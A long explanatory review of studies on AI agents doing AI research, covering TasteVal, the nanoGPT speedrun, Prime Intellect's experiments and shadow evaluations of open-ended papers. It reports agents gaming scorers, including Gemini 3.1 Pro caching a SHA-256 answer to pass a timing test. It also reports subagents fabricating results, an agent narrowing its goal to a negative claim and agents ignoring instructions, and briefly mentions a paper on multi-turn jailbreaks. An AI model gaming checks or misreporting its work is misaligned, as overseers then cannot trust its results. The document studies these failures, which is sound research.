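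The experts also usually tested one change per experiment. Fable 5.1 bundled several training runs into one experiment, so it rarely dropped an idea partway through. If the first of four bundled runs shows that an idea is hopeless, the other three still go ahead and waste GPU time. Experts cancelled more than five experiments per run, while Fable 5.1 cancelled fewer than one, usually because of a bug.

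One reason a model with these habits can match the experts may be that the habits do little harm to its score on TasteVal. Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks to have quick scoring with little noise. On four tasks, they repeated 24 experiments nine times each and found that chance variation was about a fifth of the typical change in score from one experiment to the next. When real differences are that much larger than the noise, an agent can usually trust a single run. In the learning-rate example, however, the noise was larger than the effect, so an agent that never repeated a run would often have picked the wrong rate.

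TasteVal also rewards an explanation only if it leads to a better score. A Researcher that improves a model for the wrong reason gets full credit, as a competitor would. It doesn't have to show that the improvement also works in a larger model, because the score comes from a model small enough to train on one GPU. An AI company might still benefit from a Researcher that finds improvements on small models without understanding them, but someone would have to check which ones carry over. TasteVal says that its tasks lack some of the complications that matter most in frontier research. Because the tasks are private, outsiders can't easily judge how much those omissions matter.

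### Predicting a result before running the experiment

A researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it and can instead run experiments whose results she can't predict. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this skill separately by asking models to predict the validation scores of 1,173 completed experiments from four tasks. They based each prediction on the experiment's description, the task, and the earlier experiments in the same run with their scores.

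Each prediction's error is divided by the typical change between earlier scores in that run, so an error of 1 is as large as a typical change. Repeating the last score gives an average error of 0.608. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.211, because retraining the same model gives slightly different scores. The best models' error is about halfway between these two values.

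The average error on this test has fallen by only about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. If the trend continues, models will have closed 90% of the gap by about October 2030, much later than one might expect from a compute multiplier that doubles every three months. Models' ability to react to results may be improving faster than their ability to predict them.

Thinking more between experiments may help. In one variant, Claude Opus 5 had to generate 200,000 tokens before it could sit idle while an experiment ran. It often wrote down numerical predictions and the conditions under which it would stop an experiment early, and it read more widely. This variant cost 53% more than the ordinary scaffold, and its compute multiplier was 1.38 times as high, although the interval (0.86 to 2.18) is consistent with no gain.

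Good forecasts also depend on knowing the results of earlier work. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, tested 13 models on records of more than 2,600 AI experiments that used over 171,000 GPU-hours. Giving a model relevant research knowledge could improve its ranking of proposed changes more than switching to another model or having it reason longer. An AI company with years of private experiment records could therefore have an advantage that public tests don't capture.

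Competition work can supply such records too. *MLE-World* (2026) presents a model, trained on past attempts at machine-learning tasks, that predicts a program's score before anyone runs it. On MLE-bench contests, it predicted results better than two much larger general models. This is some evidence that practice at competitions can teach a model which experiments are worth running, at least in other competitions. The model can learn from the scores of thousands of similar programs, but a new research question has few precedents.

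### Experiments that agents propose themselves

TasteVal's Researchers decide how to approach a problem that someone else has chosen. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gave agents more freedom. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments per paper, once as a single agent and once as a team. For each experiment, they set a threshold that the result had to pass and estimated the probability that it would. They also ranked the five by how worthwhile they were to run. Separate agents then attempted all 415 experiments, whatever their rank.

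Three language models judged the results, and two of them also searched the literature for similar work. They rated 194 experiments as sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way that wasn't obvious.

The forecasts were useful but not very accurate. Kanke scored them with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), so lower is better. The agents scored 0.192. A forecaster who always gave the average pass rate from the other papers would have scored 0.240. A fresh copy of the same model that had read only the paper and the five proposals did about as well as the agent that had chosen the experiments, even though that agent, when working alone, had also searched the literature and had access to the code.

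The agents' rankings of their proposed experiments added little to the order in which they had written them down. An agent's top-ranked experiment was the one the judges valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick, but the experiment it had written down first did about as well. Agents tended to write down the obvious experiments first and then rank them near the top.

Whether an experiment passed its threshold was also a poor summary of what it found. For one paper, four sets of proposals included a test of whether a model's own prediction errors do more damage than random errors of the same size. Three of the experiments passed with a threshold of 5 percentage points' difference, while the fourth failed with a threshold of 8. All three judges read all four results as support for the hypothesis. An agent that treated the threshold like a competition metric would have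 recorded the fourth result as a failure and perhaps abandoned a good hypothesis.

Some experiments ran as planned but produced no informative evidence. GPT-6 Luna's experiments were sound about as often as those of the larger GPT-6.1 Sol, but the judges found informative evidence in 38% of Luna's sound experiments, compared with 74% of Sol's. Sol more often designed tests whose results would count for or against the hypothesis.

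Language models made all these judgements, and two of the three judges were also among the models under test. The agents knew that every experiment would run, so they had little reason to rank carefully. There was no human comparison, so it is unclear whether researchers would have ranked the proposals any better. Kanke suggests giving agents and human researchers the same limited budget for their own proposals, and letting them revise their plans after the first results.

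## Does optimising a fixed score produce new methods?

An agent can get a good score using only methods it already knows. But people competing on a fixed score have sometimes invented new methods, and a few of those are now standard in AI. If scored contests tend to produce new methods, agents that do well in them might soon produce some too.

### The common task framework

Researchers in machine learning were competing on shared datasets long before Kaggle. Donoho (2017), a statistician, describes the arrangement in *50 Years of Data Science* as the "common task framework", a name he takes from the linguist Mark Liberman. It has three parts:

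- a public training dataset that gives some measurements and the right answer for each case
- a group of competitors who all try to learn a rule that predicts the answer
- a referee that runs each rule on hidden test data and automatically reports a score

A Kaggle contest has all three. Donoho considers the framework the crucial and underappreciated reason for the success of predictive modelling. The ranking shows whose method is better, so competitors don't have to argue about it. When a method raises the score, others copy it and try to improve on it. He also cites Liberman's observation that progress usually comes from many small improvements, and that a gain of 1% can be worth celebrating.

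In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), Donoho argues that some fields are close to the point where researchers can build on each other's work almost immediately, because they share everything needed to reproduce it. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) recommends the framework as a protection against faulty evaluation, but warns that communities that adopt it can end up focusing only on the metric.

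### ImageNet

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. From 2010 to 2017, its creators ran a yearly contest in which programs trained on about 1.2 million photographs and then sorted new ones into 1,000 categories. A program made an error when the right category wasn't among its five best guesses. The winners in 2010 and 2011 used image features designed by hand and had error rates of about 28% and 26%. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network that learned its own features. Its error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

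Most of the network's parts already existed. Researchers had been using convolutional networks, which look for the same patterns all over an image, since the 1980s. Krizhevsky and his colleagues built a much larger one and trained it for nearly a week on two gaming GPUs. They also used recent techniques, including dropout, which Hinton's group had just developed to reduce overfitting by randomly switching off parts of the network during training. The contest showed the field how well the combination worked, and within a few years nearly all the leading entries were neural networks.

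The 2015 ImageNet contest brought attention to a newer idea, residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. The winning team, from Microsoft, used them in its entry. They made it possible to train much deeper networks, and today's language models still use them.

### The Netflix Prize

In 2006 Netflix, which then rented DVDs by post, offered a million dollars to anyone who could predict customers' film ratings with 10% less error than its own system. It published about 100 million ratings of 17,770 films by 480,000 customers. In a table with a row for each customer and a column for each film, almost 99% of the cells would be empty.

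Matrix factorisation fills in the empty cells by giving every customer and every film a short list of numbers. To predict a rating, the program multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Suppose the first number reflects comedy and the second violence. A customer with the numbers (1.0, −0.5) and a film with (0.8, 0.4) give 1.0 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, so the program predicts a rating 0.6 stars above average. In practice, the program adjusts the numbers until its predictions fit the known ratings, and nobody decides what each number means.

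Matrix factorisation was older than the Netflix Prize, but in December 2006 a competitor writing as Simon Funk published a simple, fast version. Other teams adopted it, and it became a standard tool for recommending products.

The team that won the Netflix Prize in 2009 had blended hundreds of models, and Netflix never put the final blend into service. The company said the extra accuracy didn't justify the engineering work, and its business was moving to streaming by then. It did use two methods from an earlier stage of the contest, one of which was matrix factorisation. The contest popularised matrix factorisation within months, but much of the later work went into ensembling.

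### The nanoGPT speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun is much closer to frontier AI research. Entrants in this open contest compete to train a 124-million-parameter language model to a validation loss of 3.28 in the least time on eight H100 GPUs. Validation loss measures the model's average error in predicting the next token, and a model that always gave the right token a probability of about 4% would have a loss of 3.28. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which together cut the training time 31-fold, from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

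The third record introduced a new optimiser, Muon. An optimiser is the rule for changing a model's parameters after each batch of text. Most of the parameters are arranged in matrices, so the change to each one is also a matrix. That matrix is a sum of changes in separate directions, each with its own strength. A few directions usually dominate, and the model learns slowly in the others.

Muon makes all the directions about equally strong. Finding each direction separately would be slow, so Muon repeatedly multiplies and adds whole matrices in a way that changes every strength at once. In one version used in the speedrun, each round turns a strength s into

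2s − 1.5s³ + 0.5s⁵.

A strength of 0.1 becomes 0.20, then 0.39, 0.69, 0.97 and 1.00. A strength of 0.5 reaches 1.00 in two rounds.

Muon cut the speedrun record by about 21%, from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. Developers have since used it to train much larger models, including GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, about 8,000 times as many as the speedrun model.

Other speedrun methods have spread too. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says that many of the latest improvements to nanochat, his program for training small chat models, came from the speedrun (quoted in Willison, 2026). With nanochat, he can spend about $73 on computing to train a model that beats GPT-2, a 2019 model, on a set of 22 tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000. The speedrun accounts for only part of that saving.

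Most of the progress in the speedrun itself came from existing ideas. METR sorted the 77 records by the origin of their ideas, with help from Claude Code. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster in total. Adapted ideas made it another 3.0 times faster, and ideas invented in the speedrun another 1.6 times. Because these factors multiply, we compare their logarithms, and by that measure invented ideas account for about 14% of the speedup.

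Invention became more common over time. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but a third of the later records were inventions. We would expect this if entrants use the best published ideas first and need new ones once those run out.

### How these contests differ from most on Kaggle

| Contest | Duration | How methods spread | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 2010–2017 | Papers and yearly workshops | Error fell from 28% to about 2% |
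| Netflix Prize | 2006–2009 | Online forum, and interim prizes that required winners to publish | Error fell by 10% |
| nanoGPT speedrun | Since 2024 | Public code for every record | Training became 31 times faster by March 2026 |
| Typical Kaggle contest | Weeks or months | Shared notebooks, and winners' accounts afterwards | Top teams often finish very close together |

A long contest gives people time to build on each other's methods. Kaggle contests usually end before anyone can improve on the winning solution, although a good method can spread through later contests, as XGBoost did.

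Kaggle competitors share a lot of code, but a team with a valuable new idea has a reason to keep it secret until the deadline. Speedrun entrants have to publish their code to claim a record, so the next person can start from it the same day.

The room for improvement also matters. The 2012 network made about 40% fewer errors than the runner-up, so its advantage was obvious. In many tabular contests, the best teams are already close to the limit set by randomness that no model can predict. A new method could gain very little there, while ensembling reliably gives a small improvement.

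Finally, a method has to be useful outside the contest. Deotte's rule that people listen to about 72% of a podcast is no help with any other dataset. Faster language-model training is useful to every AI company, although METR warns that some tricks that work on a 124-million-parameter model may not work on a frontier model. Even for ImageNet, *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy didn't consistently do better on six practical image datasets.

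These three contests are well known because useful methods came out of them or spread through them. Other shared tasks have run for years and produced only small gains. The three cases therefore show that competing on a fixed score can lead to new methods, but we can't tell from them how often it does.

An agent on MLE-bench has even less reason to invent new methods than a Kaggle competitor. It works alone for 24 hours, and it can win a medal by matching scores people reached years ago. A medal is therefore weak evidence of whether the agent could invent anything. The speedrun is a better test because the record keeps improving and agents have to beat the best existing code.

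### What agents have added to the speedrun

Four records set between late 2025 and early 2026 are each credited to an AI system and a person. Two of them, from the systems Hiverge and Locus, cut the training time by about 1.2% and 0.9%. METR rated none of the four as a deep idea, but considered them similar to recent human records. Another system, Station, found that the program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months. We don't know how much people directed these systems, or how many failed attempts came before each record.

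Later AI systems made larger gains. According to BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results*, an automated system from the company Recursive cut the record by 2.8%, from 79.7 seconds to 77.5.

Most of the recent evidence comes from a separate track for optimisers. Entrants can change only the optimiser and related settings, such as the learning rate, and not the model or the data. The score is the number of training steps needed to reach the target loss.

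In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect describes running two agents on this track for two weeks, one using Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5. Together they did about 10,000 training runs, and staff intervened about 100 times. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry.

But the agents depended on human inventions. Human entrants were publishing new optimisers while the experiment ran, and Claude's record used one of them, Contra-Muon. Claude found it only because a restart led it to check for new entries. Prime Intellect concluded that the agents were very good at tuning settings and combining methods, but struggled to think of new ideas and needed new human records to keep improving.

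In one phase of the experiment, every idea had to pass a novelty check, and neither agent could improve on the baseline. The company published the ideas from this phase, none of which the agents got to work.

Prime Intellect then ran a larger experiment with newer models, described in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026). It made 153 attempts with 18 models, none of which had internet access. The models started from an entry that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human entry had a claimed count of 2,600.

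| Model | Best result (steps) | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% |

Two attempts by the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after 24 hours, so the order of Opus 5 and Kimi K3 means little. Fable 5's lead is much larger than that, but its best attempt ran for almost nine days, longer than the others in the table.

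None of the 18 models produced a fundamentally new method. Most found similar ideas, and the strongest did better because they tested those ideas more carefully. They repeated borderline experiments, removed parts that no longer helped, and returned to rejected ideas after other parts of the program had changed. When Fable 5 could no longer improve the result with single changes, it began testing pairs of changes that each made training worse alone but helped together.

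Earlier agents were much weaker at this kind of work. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, from 2025, gave agents 19 speedrun records to reproduce, and they struggled even with detailed hints. In *NanoGPT-Bench*, a test by the company Intology, agents recovered 9.3% of the progress people had made and used most of their computing time to tune settings. These tests had different rules and budgets, so we can't read the rise from 9% to 82% as a trend. Agents have still clearly become much better at improving a speedrun score, but they haven't yet invented anything comparable to Muon.

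### Counting new ideas in TasteVal

Two other studies looked for new ideas across a wider range of tasks. In TasteVal, the benchmark that separates designing experiments from coding them, Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model with web access label 540 final submissions, 30 from each of 18 models. There were four labels:

- **Tuned:** the submission follows an existing recipe or an obvious standard approach, perhaps with new settings.
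- **Composed:** it combines published parts in a way that doesn't appear in the literature, but uses each part essentially as published.
- **Modified:** it changes the structure of at least one existing part.
- **Invented:** at least one structural part doesn't exist in the literature.

None of the 540 submissions was labelled invented. The weaker runs mostly tuned existing recipes, while the stronger ones mostly combined published parts. Before GPT-5.6 Sol, no model had more than one in 30 submissions labelled modified.

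An agent might invent a method, find that it doesn't work and submit something safer. To check for this, Jaffe and Sherburn also labelled about 1,600 individual experiments, including failed and rejected ones, from the most successful tenth of runs, and found no invented methods there either.

The human experts didn't invent anything in their submissions, of which 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. This suggests that these tasks give even good researchers little reason to invent, so the models' results may not mean that the models lack an ability that experts have.

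However, there were far fewer human submissions. The percentages fit a total of about 25, with 5 tuned, 18 composed and 2 modified. When something happens in none of n independent cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. That is 12% for the 25 human submissions and 0.6% for the models' 540. Experts could therefore invent something in one submission out of ten and still have produced none here by chance. The models' limit should be higher than 0.6%, because submissions from the same model or on the same task aren't independent.

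### Novel solutions and shortcuts

*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) tested seven models on 36 tasks. Agents had to develop models in seven tasks, speed up computer systems in 15, solve puzzles in ten and write fast GPU code in four. In each task, the agent was given a correct but deliberately poor solution and had 2 to 12 hours to improve it. A program scored the result against the starting solution and an expert's solution.

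Each model attempted each task three times, and the researchers kept the best of the three, leaving 252 solutions. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared the final code with the original, read the agent's notes and assigned each solution to one of eight categories. People reviewed every solution it labelled novel.

The largest group of solutions (44%) combined several known improvements. Only three (1.2%) still counted as novel after the review. Another 16 (6.3%) exploited a weakness in the scoring, and GPT-5.5 produced eight of those.

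In a separate part of the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro took such a shortcut when it had to speed up SHA-256, a calculation that turns data into a short fingerprint. Its program stored the answer during a warm-up and returned it during the timed test, which raised the score without making the calculation faster.

A fixed score rewards a shortcut like this as much as a real improvement, unless someone notices. Li and colleagues warn that training agents harder on the same scores could therefore produce more shortcuts instead of better research. But Jaffe and Sherburn found no shortcuts in the final submissions of the four strongest models on TasteVal, which they designed to make cheating difficult.

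The three novel solutions were modest. In one task, the agent had to ruin a neural network by changing a few of its stored bits. People normally search for the most damaging bits by calculating the effect of small changes. LongCat-2.0 instead worked out that the network depended heavily on a few bits in its normalisation layers, which rescale the network's signals. This was a new way of seeing the problem, and TasteVal's stricter definition might not have counted it as an invention.

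The 1.2% figure may be too low. The labelling model was instructed not to choose "novel" when unsure, and people reviewed only the solutions it had labelled novel, so their review could remove false positives but not find novel solutions the model had missed. Li and colleagues didn't label any human solutions, so we don't know whether experts would have produced more than three novel ones.

A strict definition of novelty can also exclude important work. Under the instructions, a combination of known techniques isn't novel, however many an agent combines. A judge following that rule could well have put the 2012 ImageNet network in the same category as most of these solutions, since most of its parts already existed. Even Muon resembles an older optimiser, Shampoo, which gets a similar effect through slower calculations.

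### Why agents haven't invented more

The tasks explain part of the result. When an agent has 40 GPU-hours and a weak starting solution, trying published methods is a sensible way to raise the score. The experts on TasteVal and the early speedrun entrants did the same. Many of the tasks in *Beyond Final Scores* also require faster software, which known techniques can often provide.

A short budget also matters. About 19 of the 57 speedrun records from January 2025 to March 2026 were inventions, or roughly 1.3 a month from the whole community. At that rate, even an agent as inventive as all the contributors together would be more likely than not to invent nothing in eight days. But this comparison is generous to the agents, because they can run experiments much faster than people and so had far more chances to invent something in the same time. Prime Intellect's first two agents did about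 10,000 training runs in two weeks.

That experiment is also the best evidence that the agents themselves are weak at inventing methods. People were inventing optimisers for the same track at the time, so the task left room for new methods, but the agents couldn't improve on the baseline when they had to produce their own ideas. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since many people were competing and we see only the ideas that worked. The models were also older than Fable 5. Prime Intellect says it can't tell whether the continuing lack of novelty comes from the speedrun or from a limit of the models.

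An agent that never invents anything could still do a large part of this research. By METR's classification, about 86% of the speedrun's progress came from ideas that entrants imported or adapted. Strong competition skills should help an agent with this task of finding a promising published method, making it work in new code and tuning it. But someone has to publish the methods first, and in the first Prime Intellect experiment the human entrants still did that.

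METR suggests starting agents from a chosen point in the speedrun's history and comparing their progress with people's progress from the same point. To test for invention, the starting point would have to be later than the model's training data, because otherwise an agent could seem to invent a method it had already seen in training. Researchers could save a copy of a model and the speedrun's code today, let people continue the speedrun for six months, then give the model the saved code, a similar budget and no internet access. They could then count the methods each side found that nobody had published at the start.

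## What happens when an AI agent is given a whole research question?

In the speedrun and in TasteVal, the agents were given a problem and a way to score answers. An agent given an open research question has to choose both itself and write a paper that persuades people who know the field. Researchers have tested agents on this whole job in two ways. Some ask experts who have worked on the same question to grade the agent's paper. Others submit AI-written papers to conferences and see whether the reviewers accept them.

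### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues took the first approach in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, released in July 2026 and revised in August. They call their method a shadow evaluation because the agent shadows a study that people have already done. The agent gets the central question of a paper that isn't public yet, and the paper's authors grade its work as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the findings or remember them from training, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

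The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The first, the Personas paper, is about stable patterns in how a language model behaves. If you fine-tune a model on cheerful text and subtract the old parameters from the new ones, the difference gives a direction in which to push the model to make it more cheerful. The research question was whether changes to a model's parameters could be used to split its persona into separate traits and to measure and control each one. The agent also had to test whether these traits affected some behaviour it hadn't trained the model to show.

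The second paper is about TabPFN and similar networks for tabular data. Such a network reads labelled rows and predicts the labels of new rows in a single pass, with no further training. If the new rows differ from the labelled ones, its accuracy can fall without anyone noticing. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls and stays silent when the data change harmlessly. The alarm could not use the new rows' labels. It also had to rely on a property specific to these networks, so that it would work less well, or not at all, on an ordinary model.

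The original authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and helped set the budgets. Each agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. It had six days, $3,000 of model credits, additional GPU credits, its own Linux machine and full web access. It could hand parts of the work to subagents, further copies of the model, and check its remaining time and money at any point. One subagent saw only the finished paper and reviewed it as a NeurIPS submission. The agent could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools.

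People stepped in three times. They fixed a bug in OpenClaw, asked the agents to rewrite their papers more clearly, and added the sixth day after both agents had handed in papers that their own reviewer rated a "weak reject".

### How the authors graded the papers

The original authors rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
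| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Grader's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The engineering went much better. Apart from the OpenClaw bug, the agents overcame every technical obstacle without human help. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced typeset papers. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing, the TabPFN agent traced the fault to a missing system directory and fixed it. When a test on a second network seemed to reverse its main finding, the agent rechecked the statistics and found a mistake. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed their coauthors before the experiment, and nine of the eleven who answered on this point expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve.

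The agents were also honest about their results. Subagents made up or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case before the final draft. Both agents started with exciting claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them.

The graders liked some of the research too. They thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas. David Africa, who graded the Personas paper, singled out an unexpected finding. Fine-tuning a model on harmful answers can make it behave badly in general, but the agent found that a model could pick up the style of such answers without the bad behaviour.

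Claude Opus 4.8 had roughly matched the best experts on TasteVal, where the designers supplied the problem and the score. The two tests cover different topics and use different standards, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the agents struggled mostly with the decisions that TasteVal's designers had already made.

### Five recurring faults

The team spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs and found five recurring faults, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of the team. A competition would have exposed some of these faults much better than others.

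The agents were poor judges of what makes a publishable result. The TabPFN agent tried a handful of signals from inside the network, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent then proposed a simpler alarm based only on the network's predictions. Its AUC was 0.76 on changes the agent had made to the data artificially, but only 0.60 on real ones (guessing would give 0.5). Nguyen also thought the alarm copied earlier work.

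The Personas agent made a similar mistake with its measure. It trained models on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it, so a model could score well just by picking up the vocabulary. A competition wouldn't have exposed either mistake, because the host chooses the data and the metric, and the other teams' scores show how good a result has to be.

The second fault was a lack of creativity when the design turned out to be flawed. The AI reviewers found many of the problems that the human graders later raised. The TabPFN agent's own final review pointed out that the failure of six hand-designed statistics didn't rule out a better one. But the agents mostly responded to such criticism by adding caveats and making smaller claims, when they needed a stronger experiment or a different framing of the question. The TabPFN agent received a "weak reject"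 in each of its ten rounds of review. Africa noticed that the Personas agent's hypotheses became narrower and duller as it discarded one after another.

A competition would only partly expose this. Caveats don't raise a score, so if an agent responded this way, its score would stop rising. But the best teams' scores eventually stop rising too, and an agent that lacks creativity can often still raise its score by ensembling.

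Third, the agents rarely went back and started again. The TabPFN agent tried six approaches in its first 14 hours and gave up on all of them. With more than 100 hours left, it never tried a fundamentally new approach. Instead, it changed the goal and wrote a paper arguing that the detector it had been asked for couldn't exist. The Personas agent planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods, but after five hours it had some positive results from the first and ignored the other two. Both agents could have given the problem to a subagent that hadn't seen the failed attempts, but they rarely did.

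The task may have encouraged the TabPFN agent to settle for a negative result, because it had to produce a paper and couldn't report that it had failed. In a competition, sticking with a bad approach would show up as a bad score. It would also be easier to correct, because a scaffold like AIDE can use validation scores to return to an earlier solution. Competitors also can't replace the task with an easier one.

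Competitions are best at exposing the fourth fault, poor use of resources. *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the two agents spent only $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000. One declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that the agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text written by people, who work much more slowly.

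Agents can also stop early on scored tasks. In PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which agents fine-tune small language models within a time limit, the people running it had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early. Extra time is easy to use in a competition because the agent can always train another model, but in open-ended research it also has to work out what is worth doing.

Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions. NeurIPS allows nine pages, and both papers ran onto a tenth, so the conference would have rejected them without review. The agents were supposed to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough. They acknowledged these rules at first but later ignored them. Each agent also had one paid review from refine.ink, the strongest reviewing tool available, but only one used it. Kirgis and colleagues think that instructions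 get lost when an agent condenses its earlier work to free up space in its context window.

Competitions do expose the most basic form of this fault, because an agent that forgets the required file format gets no score. But a competitor has few other instructions to remember, and an MLE-bench attempt lasts one day, not six.

The graders mainly complained about the agents' choice of data and experiments and about their conclusions. Competitions hardly test these parts of research. Even if an agent stopped wasting its budget and followed every instruction, the graders could still reject its paper.

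### How far to trust the result

Two papers are a very small sample. The study had five runs in total, including two pilots and a later repeat, and all had similar failures. Kirgis and colleagues accept that the results may not carry over to other kinds of research, such as small extensions of earlier work, and that they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended questions like these.

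The graders weren't neutral either. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own approaches to the same questions. Africa remarked that the agent's paper missed the point of his own. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the papers were clearly poor, and they have released the reviews so that other experts can judge. Their reply is fair for most of the criticisms, because a circular measure or a sweeping conclusion from a few failed attempts is a fault whatever approach the grader prefers. The AI reviewers, which had no approach of their own to defend, also rejected the papers. But they may reject nearly everything, and we can't rule this out because the study had no good paper for comparison.

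Some of the team are known for arguing that AI systems are unlikely to improve themselves into a runaway superintelligence soon. They disclose this and say they want to include people who expect the opposite in future. Their coauthors still gave agents some chance of success. Their median estimate in the survey was a 30% chance that an agent would earn at least a weak accept.

The scaffold may also have held the agents back. The OpenClaw bug forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the Personas run, and the agent lost some of its context each time. But the paper from the run with fewer restarts wasn't clearly better. After the pilot runs, the team asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold using the logs. The model made some of the same mistakes as the agents, such as changing many rules based on a single case.

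As a further check, they repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. Whenever the agent stopped early with budget left, a program restarted it and gave it a fresh review of its paper. This solved the problem of unspent money, but the agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing by the time it began testing its chosen solution on a larger scale. It found a real dataset that had changed over time or between settings, which the first agent had mostly done without. But its experiments were again too small, it contributed nothing new, and its draft had badly formatted figures.

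A different scaffold and a different company's model produced much the same result, so a fault specific to OpenClaw is unlikely to explain it. A scaffold designed for long research projects might still do better.

The hardest objection to answer is that no human researcher attempted the same task in six days. The original authors had months and used far more GPU time. Kirgis and colleagues reply that each agent had only one question from a longer paper, that the authors had judged the computing budget sufficient, and that neither of the original agents used all of it. Lack of resources is therefore a poor excuse for the choices the graders criticised, but we still don't know whether a good researcher would have written an acceptable paper in six days. Main conferences also accept only about 20% to 30% of submissions, according to The Decoder's *AI generated paper passes peer review before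 planned withdrawal*, so the reasons for the rejections are better evidence than the scores.

### Newer models and a study in the natural sciences

Models have improved since these runs. On TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 has a compute multiplier nearly three times that of Opus 4.8. OpenAI also says GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, as Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Neither fact shows that a newer model would have answered the two questions, but the rejections may no longer reflect what the best agents can do.

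Kirgis and colleagues plan to run shadow evaluations regularly, starting with more papers and with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. Testing the strongest models may be difficult because Anthropic deliberately limits what Fable 5 can do in frontier AI research, so a poor result could reflect those limits rather than a lack of ability. Other tests of newer models still include scored tasks. For instance, when METR tested Opus 5.5 before its release, one of its five tasks was a low-budget version of the nanoGPT speedrun.

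*Real science is harder than benchmarks* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) is a similar study in the natural sciences from about the same time. Specialised AI research systems wrote full papers, and domain experts compared each one with a human original. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the originals were already public and that the experts hadn't written them. The experts therefore weren't grading a rival to their own work, but the AI systems might have seen the original findings.

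### AI-written papers that passed peer review

Some AI-written papers have already satisfied human reviewers. The best-known came from AI Scientist-v2, a Sakana AI system that comes up with ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. In 2025 the team submitted three papers to a workshop at ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' permission. Reviewers gave one of them scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it in the top 45% of the papers reviewed, according to The Brighter Side of News' *The AI Scientist takes a big step toward end-to-end automation*. The team then withdrew it, as agreed in advance.

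The Decoder reports that people supplied the topic and picked the most promising papers to submit. Sakana judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference. If each paper had a 70% chance and the decisions were independent, the chance that at least one of three would get in was

1 − 0.3³ = 0.97.

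Even if each paper had only a 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in three would be 66%. One success out of three is therefore weak evidence that the system was as good as the typical author at the workshop. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), the team's own account, acknowledges the lower bar. It also reports that newer underlying models produced better papers, as judged by the team's automated reviewer, so later versions may do better.

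Zochi, a system from Intology, met a higher standard when ACL 2025, a major conference on language processing, accepted its paper for the main proceedings. The paper presents an automated method for getting round a language model's safeguards over several turns of conversation. Intology's staff helped prepare the manuscript, reviewed it internally and helped answer the conference's reviewers. Readers also can't tell from an acceptance like this how many other papers the system wrote, or how many of them reviewers rejected.

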